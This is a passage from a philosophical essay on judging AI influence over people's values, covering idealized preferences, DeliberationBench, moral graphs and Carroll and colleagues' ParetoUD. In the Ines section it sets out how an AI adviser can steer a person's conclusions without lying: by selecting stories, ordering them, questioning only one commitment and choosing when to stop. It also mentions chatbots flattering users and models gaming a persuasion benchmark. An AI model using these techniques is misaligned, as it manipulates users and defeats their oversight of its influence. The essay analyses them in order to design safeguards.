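In *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel summarizes and answers, David Enoch asks why we should replace a person's actual responses with improved ones. We put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time and the watch could show the wrong one. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and the batteries would be pointless. Improving the judge therefore seems to assume a right answer independent of the judge. But many philosophers who rely on idealized desires deny this, since they hold that something is good for Alice *because* her informed self would want it.

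Sobel replies that the improvements are meant to give the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. The organizers of a careful ice-cream tasting cleanse the tasters' palates, make sure the tasters are equally hungry for each flavour, and vary the order. The organizers can do this without believing one flavour is objectively best, and they can run the test double-blind so that nobody steers it towards a favourite. Enoch rejects this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

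Sobel's tasting analogy seems to explain why information improves people's judgments about their own welfare. It helps less with the circularity, because a tasting leaves the taster's palate much as it was. If the influence has changed the palate, careful tasting will accurately show what the changed person likes, so someone who had become a vampire would still prefer blood even if she cleansed her palate between glasses.

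Sobel also notes the common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want. He takes this uncertainty as a sign that philosophers did not adopt the theory to get the answers they already favoured, since it would be a poor tool for that. This is a fair defence of the philosophers, but the same uncertainty helps a company that claims a fully informed Alice would approve of its product, because Alice can't easily prove the claim wrong.

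Another difficulty is that one person may have many idealized selves who disagree. Suppose that a young lawyer must spend a year in a monastery and a year on a trading floor to become fully informed. She may find the traders shallow if she goes to the monastery first, or the monks idle if she starts on the trading floor. Either way, she ends up with the same information about both lives. More facts won't settle which order was right, or how much weight to give a simple principle that conflicts with a persistent intuition.

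She could choose the procedure herself, but her present views about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. She could instead use the procedure her idealized self would choose, but she would need to know which idealized self to ask. A procedure needs more to justify it than the approval of the person who emerges from it. The sect recruit who has been taught that isolation cures pride would approve of isolation as a procedure, so brainwashing can pass this check as easily as study can.

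The philosopher Alex Horne (2022) agrees that idealizing produces too many ideal selves to give a definite answer. After considering a democratic solution and one modelled on trusteeship, he concludes that the actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self to give authority to. He thinks some reflective people already deliberate roughly this way. This is an attractive account of how to make up one's own mind, but as an endorsement test it leaves the decision to the person whom the influence may have changed. Soothed Alice could well choose as her ideal an Alice who has learned not to worry about food.

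The disagreement may matter less than it seems. The lawyer's possible selves might disagree about money and solitude and still all reject a life of compulsive gambling. Then an app that hooks her on gambling fails the test whichever of them judges it. Yudkowsky builds something like this into his proposal, which measures how unpredictable an extrapolation is (its spread), how far it contradicts itself (its muddle), and how hard it would be to explain to the present person (its distance). As these increase, the AI should become reluctant to act on a "do this" much faster than on a "don't". If our remote future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that is a good reason not to let anyone destroy it, though it may be a poor reason to fill our lives with it. If the uncertainty grows too large, the AI should stop or ask its programmers rather than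 guess. (Later in the essay he treats the rules about agreement and influence as ones that might not belong in the AI's starting instructions.) This caution would stop the gambling app, but it would also hold back changes that only some of the lawyer's possible selves would welcome, including some that might be good for her.

### How an adviser can choose where reflection ends

Someone could carry out Rawls's procedure, perhaps with help, whereas nobody can become fully informed. But the helper may be able to decide which views the person ends up with, without saying anything false.

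Suppose Ines has two children, Leo and Maya, and 40,000 euros in savings. A special school that costs 30,000 euros would help Leo greatly. Ines believes that she should spend equally on her children, that she should pay for whatever a child of hers badly needs, and that she should never go into debt. She holds all three commitments equally strongly and has not noticed that they conflict. Paying for the school and spending as much on Maya would take 60,000 euros, more than she has. She can keep any two of the commitments by giving up the third.

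| What Ines keeps | What she drops | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spending and meeting needs | Avoiding debt | Spends 30,000 on each child and borrows 20,000 |
| Meeting needs and avoiding debt | Equal spending | Spends 30,000 on Leo and at most 10,000 on Maya |
| Equal spending and avoiding debt | Meeting needs | Spends at most 20,000 on each, so Leo does not go |

Suppose each of Ines's three commitments has a strength of 5 out of 10, and she drops the weakest when she notices a conflict. Since all three are equally strong, she has to think harder. Now suppose she first talks to an AI adviser, which strengthens her commitments to equal spending and to meeting needs from 5 to 6 before either of them mentions the cost. When she notices the conflict, her rule against debt is the weakest, so she drops it and borrows the money. Her remaining commitments fit together, and she approves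 of the advice when she looks back on it.

If the adviser had strengthened a different pair, she would have reached a different outcome in the table and approved of it just as sincerely. This is self-validating influence, even though she reflected, reasoned correctly and reached a coherent view. Her approval therefore cannot show which of the three outcomes was right for her. If a lender had paid for the adviser, she would have reached the outcome the lender wanted.

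The adviser can start by *choosing the cases*. It tells Ines two true stories, one about a woman of forty who still resents her parents for spending more on her brother, and one about a boy who did very well at a school like the one Leo might attend. It doesn't mention a family that borrowed for school fees and lost its home.

It can also choose the order in which Ines hears things. She hears these stories before anyone brings up money, so by the time the cost appears she has firm judgments that any new principle must fit. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and other people. The order shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's and affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so training in reflection does not seem to offer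 much protection.

The adviser may also steer Ines's reflection through its choice of *arguments*. It may point out that she learned her fear of debt from grandparents who lived through a banking crisis, and that banks are safer now. This is a reasonable argument about where a belief came from. But the adviser never mentions that the same grandparents taught her to spend equally. By questioning the history of only one of her commitments, the adviser weakens that one and leaves the others alone.

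Finally, the adviser can pick *the stopping point*. As soon as Ines gives up her rule against debt, it congratulates her on thinking things through. She might have reconsidered if they had gone on to discuss how the repayments would affect Maya's university fees. After she stops, she is likely to become surer of her view. *Constructive Alignment* describes research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their earlier preferences were weak or uncertain.

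The numbers in this example are invented, and real people rarely drop a whole commitment. Ines might decide to spend equally on her children over a lifetime rather than this year. But such compromises give the adviser more possible end states to choose from. How much the adviser can do depends mainly on how settled she was beforehand. If her commitments had stood at 9, 7 and 3, the adviser would have had to add more than 4 points to the weakest to save it. That would take much more persuasion, and she would be more likely to notice. A small push determines the outcome only when she is evenly torn, but that is also when people tend to ask for advice.

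Even without an adviser, Ines's conclusion might have depended on small things, such as her mood or which friend she rang first. Yudkowsky accepts that the same is true of his own proposal, and that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could change the outcome. Such accidents make the result arbitrary, but when an adviser has a preferred outcome, the lender can predict the result even though it is still arbitrary from Ines's point of view.

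### When an AI predicts what someone would think

Ines at least did her own reflecting. Nobody can make Alice fully informed, so any verdict from her fully informed self can only be a prediction, which an AI system may make. If so, its developers decide which facts the imagined Alice learns, in what form and order, how she resolves her conflicts, and when she has thought enough. An adviser has to make these choices in a conversation that Ines could record, but the developers can make them inside a program that the real Alice never sees.

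Yudkowsky acknowledges that this leaves much to the programmers. He says that calling a process an extrapolation of Fred's wishes does not make it one, since someone could give that name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. Programmers also can't ask people how they would like to be extrapolated, because working out the answer already requires a method of extrapolation. He therefore hopes for a first method good enough to find a better one. He grants that different acceptable starting methods could lead to different final ones, each the best by its own criterion, and he doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere good to live. This would be a serious problem for an endorsement test, because judging by any of the final methods would yield approval of the route that led to it.

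Outsiders can check some of these predictions. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, medium-distance if they would agree only after long education and argument, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. A researcher could have the system predict what Alice will say after she reads an independent report on her diet, then give her the report and compare. A few hundred trials of this kind would show whether the system can predict how people respond to new information, but not whether it is right about what Alice would think after fifty years of study, which nobody can check.

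Yudkowsky thinks only short-distance extrapolation is usually defensible between people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. Yudkowsky thinks AI calls for different precautions. But both of his reasons seem to apply to a company that runs such an AI, at least until someone has tested the AI's longer-distance predictions.

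He also considers appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answer only yes or no. He is unsure about this, because a judge with present-day values might reject real moral progress. If Americans in 1800 had seen the country as it was in 2000, he suggests, even most of those who opposed slavery would have recoiled at interracial marriage. Without a Last Judge, however, the only check on the idealized verdict would come from the system that produced it.

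### Safeguards for reflection

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI systems should keep changes in people's values both endorsed on reflection and bounded against manipulation. Ines's adviser met the first requirement by manipulating her, so the second has to be separate. To meet it, a designer would need ways to detect or prevent steering without relying on Ines's approval.

The simplest is to look for conflicts before discussing anything else. An honest adviser could have asked Ines what she believed about spending, equality and debt, written down her answers, and told her that she could not act on all three. She would then have known that she faced a tie at 5, 5 and 5. AI could do this well, because it can compare hundreds of a person's stated commitments and find clashes that the person would miss. The written answers would also let someone measure later how far the conversation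 had moved her. They would be an imperfect baseline, because, as *Constructive Alignment* stresses, asking people about their preferences can itself change them.

Several advisers would help if they favoured different things. Suppose three of them each add a point to a different pair of Ines's commitments. Every commitment belongs to two of the pairs, so all three commitments rise to 7 and tie again, which leaves the decision to her. This works only if the advisers are equally persuasive and she hears all of them before she settles. If she hears one, drops a commitment and then consults the others, the first adviser has probably already decided the outcome.

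Agreement among advisers is informative only if they reached it separately. If three advisers each independently chose one of the three outcomes at random, they would all agree one time in nine, and five advisers would all agree one time in 81. But three assistants built on the same underlying model could agree every time, for a reason that has nothing to do with Ines. She could not tell from their different brand names whether they shared a model.

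Reversing the order is hard because Ines can reflect on the question for the first time only once. If she decides to borrow and then hears about the family that lost its home, she will judge their case as someone who has already decided. Researchers can give different people different orders, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did, which shows how much the order affects people's answers but not what Ines would have concluded. Prediction has a real advantage here, because a system that predicts her reflection could run it in many orders without affecting her. It could only try a sample of them, since ten cases have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and the results would also depend on who chose the ten cases.

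Designers could use the double-blind rule from Sobel's ice-cream tasting. One group would collect cases and arguments, a second would present them, and neither would know which conclusion anyone hoped for. This would have stopped a lender from choosing the stories, but it would not stop an adviser from leaning towards whatever earlier users rated highly, because training can produce that preference without anyone intending it.

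Convergence checks compare the decisions that all these routes lead to. If Ines borrows the money whatever the order and whoever advises her, the order and the choice of adviser probably don't explain her decision, but something common to all the routes still might. For example, if every route included a few weeks on a strongly addictive drug, every version of her might end up wanting the drug because of its effect on people. An evaluator would have to remove suspected causes one at a time and check whether the versions of her still agreed.

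If the routes lead to different plans, the system should tell Ines so. She would learn that her values allow three coherent plans but don't determine which to choose, which is more useful than a confident recommendation and harder to exploit. A company might not want to tell her, since users may prefer an adviser that gives them an answer. Ines would also struggle to discover the omission herself, because she would have to notice that a story was missing. Her sister, who took no part in the conversation, could read the transcript and ask why it hardly mentions debt.

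## Judging by other people

Ines's sister could notice the missing story because the adviser had never influenced her. Under the third-person standard, an evaluator judges an influence by the verdict of people who did not undergo it. The system that converted Bob has not converted a stranger who only reads a log of what it showed him. The stranger is also a real person, so the evaluator can ask for her opinion, whereas a fully informed Alice's would have to be predicted. Because there are many strangers, the evaluator can also show Ines's case to one group in one order and to another in the reverse order, without telling either group who paid for the adviser.

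Relying on strangers puts their opinions in place of the person's own, which endorsement tests were supposed to avoid. How serious this drawback is depends on what the strangers judge.

Suppose Omar discusses taxes with an AI system every evening for a month and comes to favour a wealth tax, which he used to oppose. Outsiders could judge *the process* by reading the conversations and checking whether the system lied, flattered him or left out the main objections. They don't need a view about wealth taxes to do this, and Omar may keep any opinion that an honest conversation leads him to. But a month of conversations is a lot to read, and outsiders may miss a bias that lies only in which true things the system mentioned.

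Outsiders could instead judge *the resulting change* by comparing the person's opinions before and after. This doesn't require a record of the conversations, and it works fairly well for Alice, since a doctor can say whether her diet has become worse. In Omar's case, outsiders will probably call the change an improvement if they support a wealth tax and a mistake if they oppose one.

Outsiders could also *compare the change with one that a trusted procedure produces*. They would find out how people like Omar change their minds when they discuss wealth taxes under conditions that almost everyone considers fair, and check whether he moved in the same direction. Outsiders can do this without deciding whether a wealth tax is a good idea, but they have to agree on the procedure, and someone has to have tried it on the same question.

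### Chatbots and deliberative polls

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *DeliberationBench*, using the deliberative poll as the trusted procedure. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this kind of poll in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then survey the same people again. The change in answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

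The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how AI chatbots should behave, and others concerned taxes, benefits, energy or voting. The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans online and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation in which they sent between two and ten messages. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic. The rest, a control group, talked to the same models about travel, to account for any change in answers caused merely by chatting with an AI system or thinking about the questions.

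According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the only instruction the researchers gave the models in the policy conversations was to keep their name and maker secret, because the study was meant to measure how the models influence people by default. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and explore their own views.

About 44 percent of those who discussed a policy topic said that the conversation had changed their views. On average, a participant's answer moved by 0.94 points on the general political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. (Some of that movement is probably noise, since people often give slightly different answers when someone asks them twice.)

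For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in support in their own study with that in the earlier poll. Proposals that had gained support among the deliberating citizens also tended to gain support among people who discussed them with a chatbot. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). In the control group, the researchers found no evidence of an association for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). That group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so they could have missed a weak association. Still, the contrast suggests that the association depended on discussing the topic itself.

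The effect on disagreement was different. The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls, but after the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The rise was significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so it is uncertain whether the policy discussions caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (a rise of 0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear more than human opponents would have, though they did not confirm this in their analysis.

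### Why similar shifts can have different causes

Two procedures can move average opinion by the same amount while affecting people differently. In an invented example, ten people rate a wealth tax from 0 to 10, and five of them oppose it.

| | Each of five opponents | Each of five supporters | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| After a deliberative poll | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
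| After chatbot conversations | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Average support rose by one point in both cases. In the poll, opponents heard arguments they hadn't considered. The chatbot told supporters they were right and didn't change opponents' views.

Even if everyone had moved by the same amount in both cases, the causes could differ. A woman might go from 2 to 4 because she learned how the tax would work, or because the chatbot sounded confident. The two procedures may also share a bias. The experts who prepare briefing materials may hold many of the same assumptions as the people who wrote the models' training text. If so, a poll and a chatbot would push people in the same direction even where those assumptions are wrong.

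Hewitt and colleagues accept that chatbots may change beliefs in very different ways from deliberation, and they warn against using the benchmark as a training target. If developers rewarded a model for moving average support from 5 to 6, it could learn to do so with flattery or frightening stories and score as well as if it had used sound arguments. Training could also make a good model worse by penalizing it for moving people in the opposite direction from the poll, even if it did so by telling them a relevant fact that the briefing materials left out. The researchers would rather have someone investigate each large divergence separately, and they are especially concerned about divergences that benefit the company that made the model.

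They also acknowledge that deliberative polling isn't neutral. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefings, the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants in both studies were in the United States. The polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration, where the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

This last limitation is hard to fix without losing independence. An evaluator faces the same problem when choosing a date for consulting someone's earlier self. A new poll would be up to date, but many of its participants, and perhaps the people who write its briefings, would already be using the models it is supposed to help evaluate.

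The comparison is more useful for monitoring a model than for judging what happened to one user. If a model usually moves people in the same direction as deliberation does, that is mild evidence in its favour, but the model could still have misled Omar.

### Judging whether someone has become wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people which changes from one value to another were gains in wisdom. They wanted to find values that developers could train AI models on, and they thought voting would favour average values over wiser ones.

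A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI model should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If someone began with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when they made similar choices themselves. It then tried to keep only the considerations that they regarded as part of living well. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy would count as a value.

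GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers define a new value as wiser than an old one in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one there. This could be because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one against other important concerns. Where a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, contained 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants judged, for example, that helping users put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints.

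A convert could believe that he meets this definition. Bob no longer needs his old trust in official accounts, and he would say he now sees what was really important about it, which was wanting the truth. The definition therefore does little to screen out self-validating influence unless outsiders apply it, as they did here.

Outsiders may also be able to recognize good judgment that comes from experiences they haven't had. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant said that she had had an abortion or had considered one. The value these women expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants gave their judgments, this value rose in the ranking when the researchers used PageRank, a method that search engines use to rank web pages, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. Under PageRank, support for one value also counts towards any value that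 other participants judged wiser. The rise under PageRank is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one topic, and only 22 percent of those 60 conversations produced that value.

The study also relied on GPT-4 at almost every stage, including conducting the interviews and writing the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues say they designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the results and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story about someone moving in the opposite direction and showing it to a different group. If a majority thought that this person had also become wiser, the arrow would probably reflect the storytelling more than the values.

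The researchers report that 89 percent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place on the graph, even when others had judged a different value wiser. That is a good result for a process that needs public acceptance. But as evidence about the process, it again relies on a post-influence standard, because participants answered after taking part, which typically took 15 minutes.

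Work on the idea has continued, though mostly in theory. In his *Wise AI* proposal, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open-source model on data of this kind within four to six months and have crowd workers evaluate it. His final report on the grant says that other sources completed the funding, but gives no results. In the main successor, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to represent people's values together with the reasons for them. A system that recorded only Omar's preferences would register that he now favours a wealth tax. If it also recorded his reasons, it might help to show whether he had reconsidered what was important or had drifted under outside pressure.

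Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their open questions include whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations, and how to tell whether an AI system is helping someone think about a moral decision or subtly manipulating them. Recording reasons gives outsiders more to examine, but a system that can shape a person's opinion may also be able to supply the reasons for it.

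### Whose rating of an illness counts

Health economists have argued for decades about whether to trust the judgment of people who have lived with an illness or people who haven't. Many health systems compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as a smaller number, called its utility. Researchers obtain this number by asking people how good or bad the condition is, and patients and the public often give different answers.

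Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014) say in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations* that studies internationally have almost always found that patients mostly value their own health more highly than the public values the same condition. They tested whether this is also true in New Zealand, using the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes someone's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. They compared how 396 members of the public had valued 13 such descriptions in 1999 with how 2,099 injured New Zealanders valued their own health between 2007 and 2009.

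The choice of judge can change which treatments a health service pays for. Suppose the public rates a condition at 0.5 and patients who have it rate it at 0.7. One treatment would cure a patient who has ten years to live. Another would extend a patient's life by ten years without improving the condition.

| Treatment | Calculation | QALYs by the public's rating | QALYs by patients' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
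| Cure for ten years | 10 × (1 − utility) | 5 | 3 |
| Ten extra years with the condition | 10 × utility | 5 | 7 |

The treatments are equally good by the public's rating, but by the patients' rating the one that extends life is more than twice as good as the cure. So when patients say that their lives are going well, the case for keeping them alive gets stronger and the case for curing them gets weaker.

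Agencies that assess treatments differ on whose ratings to use. Those in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands advocate using the public's ratings, while Sweden's prefers patients' ratings, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a case study of patients with chronic low back pain. People who favor the public's ratings often argue that the public pays for the treatment, while those who favor patients' ratings often argue that patients know what their health is like and others can only imagine it.

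These arguments address different questions. Paying for a treatment may entitle the public to a say in how a health service spends its money, but it doesn't help them know what an illness is like. Similarly, Omar's fellow citizens have some stake in how AI systems change voters' opinions, because those opinions affect them too, but they have less of a claim to decide whether Alice should stop worrying about food.

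It is also unclear which group is mistaken. Patients may have lowered their standards, or they may have found good things in their lives that the public overlooks. Critics can be too quick to explain contentment as adaptation, as Barnes argued about disability. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of 82 articles, sorts the arguments into 16 themes that favour patients' values and 19 that favour the public's. A large group of the arguments for using patients' values concerns the public's failures in valuing health states.

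*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that the debate often confuses whose values to use with what those people should be asked to value. Patients are also members of the public, and either group could rate their own current health or a condition described to them. In the New Zealand comparison, patients rated their own health while the public rated described conditions, so the groups differed in both respects. Researchers could separate the two by also asking patients to rate descriptions of conditions they don't have. If patients rated those conditions no higher than the public did, their higher ratings of their own health would seem to come from living with their condition. If they rated all conditions higher, illness might have changed their general standards.

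The same check could help with AI influence. An evaluator could ask Alice whether a stranger with her diet and medical history is eating well. If she thinks the stranger should change, she may be making an exception for herself. If she also approves of the stranger's diet, her assistant may have changed her view of food in general. The evaluator would learn more about what the assistant did from either answer than from Alice's approval of her own diet.

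### Prejudice and shared influence

Someone unaffected by an influence can still be a poor judge of it. Suppose a woman leaves a strict religious community after several months of talking to an AI system. Her former neighbours all think it corrupted her, and people in the nearest city all think it set her free. Neither group has used the system, but each judges her by values from its own upbringing, so the verdict depends largely on which group the evaluator asks.

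Outsiders' judgments may also depend on who did the influencing. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) discusses earlier studies in which people sometimes judged humans and AI systems differently. A panel might therefore forgive a human friend for telling Omar something one-sided but condemn a chatbot for the same words, or the reverse. An evaluator could hide whether the speaker was human, but this would also hide facts that may be relevant, such as that the chatbot's maker would profit from Omar's new opinion, or that the chatbot was having similar conversations with millions of other people.

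Outsiders also change their minds when someone gives them arguments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports an experiment in which younger and older adults judged two dilemmas about a runaway trolley, then read counterarguments written by a language model. When the dilemma was whether to pull a switch so that the trolley would kill one person instead of several, 32.31 percent of participants reversed their judgment. When it was whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, 36.92 percent did. Good arguments from a human might have worked as well, and some participants may have been right to change their minds. But a panel reviewing a month of Omar's conversations might well ask an AI assistant to summarize them, and the summary could influence its verdict.

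If the assistant is the same system that influenced Omar, the panel and Omar share an influence. This can happen even if nobody on the panel uses AI for the case, because they may have used it for years at work and at home. Suppose an assistant moves all its users 10 points towards some opinion, and an evaluator compares Omar's change with the average change among other people.

| Share of other people who use the assistant | Their average change | Omar's change | Difference that the evaluator sees |
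|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The assistant has the same effect on Omar in each row, but the evaluator finds that effect harder to detect as more people use the assistant, and once everyone uses it, Omar looks normal.

Choosing panel members who use a different company's assistant may not help much. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between their six models in how they changed people's views, although participants' opinions of the conversations varied considerably, with GPT-5, for example, rated less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026) finds that language models draw on a narrower set of moral values than people do and reproduce human judgments only where people largely agree. If people often ask such models for moral advice, judges and the people they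 judge could come to overlook the same considerations.

An evaluator could look for judges who don't use AI assistants. But as assistants spread, these people will become less typical, and some will have avoided AI because they already distrust it. The evaluator could instead pay a random group of users to give up their assistants for six months before they judge anyone. Their opinions of AI would then have less to do with why they gave it up, but they would still hold views they had formed while using it, and they would spend the six months talking to friends who still used it.

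## Requiring several judges to agree

An evaluator who doubts every available judge could accept an influence only if several of them approve. Luke wanted his doctor's reminders before they began and is glad of them now, so they pass. Converted Bob approves of his conversion but original Bob does not, so it fails. The rule is attractive because an influence that produced one of the approvals may not have produced the others. The evaluator also doesn't have to say which Bob is the real one, since either can block the influence.

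### Advertising judged by old tastes and new ones

Economists faced this problem with advertising that changes what people like, because they usually measure the benefit of a product by how much people want it. *Advertising and Welfare* (Dixit and Norman, 1978) found that firms advertise more than is good for society, even judged by the tastes people have after the advertising, and even when the firms' profits count toward society's gain. If there is also too much advertising judged by people's earlier tastes, the economist doesn't have to choose which tastes to use.

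A firm with no competitors shows how this can happen. Suppose it sells 10,000 bottles of perfume at 10 euros each and is considering one more campaign, which would cost 1,000 euros. The campaign would let it charge 10.05 euros and still sell 100 more bottles, which cost 5.05 euros each to make. It would gain 500 euros from the higher price on the first 10,000 bottles and 500 euros from the extra 100, so it would break even.

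The first 500 euros only moves from the buyers to the firm, so it is not a gain for society. Judged by the new tastes, the extra bottles are worth about 10.05 euros each to their buyers, about 5 euros more than they cost to make, so society spends 1,000 euros to gain 500. Judged by the old tastes, the result is slightly worse, because nobody would have paid even 10 euros for the extra bottles.

For a small campaign, judged by the new tastes, the change in welfare is roughly

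$$\Delta W \approx \Delta \pi - x\,\Delta p,$$

where $\Delta \pi$ is the change in profit, $x$ is the number of bottles the firm already sells and $\Delta p$ is the rise in price. A firm that wants the most profit keeps advertising until another campaign would add nothing, so $\Delta \pi$ is zero. If that last campaign still raises the price, $\Delta W$ is negative and the firm has gone too far. Dixit and Norman also studied markets with a few large firms and markets with many firms selling slightly different products, and found that the case against advertising grew stronger at each stage.

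Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the article of the same name, objected that the analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. It assumes that, before the campaign, the perfume was already going to the people who would value it most by their later tastes. But suppose the campaign makes Ana value a bottle at 30 euros, when she used to value it at 9, and has no effect on Ben, who values it at 10. When the price rises to 10.05 euros, Ben stops buying and Ana starts. By the later tastes, moving that bottle from Ben to Ana is a gain of 20 euros, and 25 such switches would cancel the loss of 500 euros. By the earlier tastes each switch is a loss of 1 euro. With enough people like Ana, the old and new tastes would disagree about the campaign, and the economist would have to choose between them after all. (Dixit and Norman published a reply in 1979 to a different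 comment, by Franklin Fisher and John McGowan, a year before Shapiro's appeared.)

The calculation also leaves out any extra enjoyment the advertising creates, which advertisers might want to count. A woman who now finds the perfume glamorous may enjoy it more than she used to, including the bottles she would have bought anyway. To count this, an economist would have to compare her satisfaction under her old and new tastes. The calculation avoids that comparison by applying one set of tastes at a time to both outcomes.

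### When every possible self has a veto

Carroll and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems, but with many more judges. Their condition, unambiguous desirability, requires that every reward function the person could come to have rates the system's policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ would expect to give to everything that happens under policy $\pi$. $\Theta$ is the set of reachable states, meaning those that at least one policy has some chance of producing. The condition comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no participant would rather leave it.

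Doing nothing always passes, since no reward function can rate it below itself. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second step based on Pareto efficiency, an idea from economics. This step removes a passing policy if every reward function rates some other passing policy at least as highly and at least one rates it higher. They call the two steps together ParetoUD.

One of their examples passes the test. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor will come to prefer whichever career Taylor enters, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst. The scores below are invented to illustrate the case.

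| What the system does | Stuck Taylor's score | Taylor the cook's score | Taylor the teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages cooking | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Encourages teaching | 10 | 5 | 10 |

All three policies pass the first step. The second step removes inaction, because every Taylor prefers either career to it. Nobody has to know whether the cook's 10 points represent as much satisfaction as the teacher's, and multiplying all the cook's scores by 1,000 would not change the result.

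But ParetoUD doesn't determine which career the system should favour. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work could use voting rules or similar methods to share the gains fairly among the selves, though some of these would require comparing the selves' scores. Until then, the developers can break the tie however they like. If a cookery school paid them, the system could steer everyone in Taylor's position into cooking and still pass, because the rule only requires that none of Taylor's selves think this worse than being stuck.

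Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories fails this test. If a policy would expose him $N$ times on average, converted Bob scores it at 100$N$ and original Bob at −100$N$, while both score inaction at zero. Original Bob therefore vetoes any policy that might expose him even once, leaving only inaction. This seems right for Bob, and it also works if he is already a convert when the system starts, because doing nothing lets him recover. But Diana's case has the same pattern of scores, so her AI trainer can never nudge her to exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often this restrictive. They suggest that if a system has no action that passes, its developers may need to ask whether they should build it at all.

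Versions of a person that may never exist also get a veto. Suppose the system could teach Bob to check his sources, which original Bob would score at 50 and converted Bob at −50. Nobody has converted Bob, but the system could, so converted Bob is reachable and blocks the lesson. If the developers deleted the conspiracy videos and the system had no other way to convert Bob, converted Bob would lose his veto and the system would be allowed to teach the lesson. The more ways a system has of changing people, the less this rule may allow it to do, even if it would never use most of them.

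Requiring agreement prevents a system from winning approval by creating more converts, because original Bob keeps his veto however many other Bobs approve. The evaluator could also add a judge whom no policy could produce, such as a fully informed Bob. That would make the first step stricter by adding a veto, but it would make the second step looser, because a policy that the fully informed Bob likes best would survive even if every other judge preferred a different one.

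### Forbidding any change

Carroll and colleagues also consider banning influence altogether. Under their constrained real-time reward objective, a system may use only policies under which the person's cognitive states develop with exactly the same probabilities as if the system had done nothing:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

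Among these policies, it picks the one with the highest total score when the person scores each step by the values they have at the time. Since the system can't affect those values, it can't raise the total by changing how the person judges.

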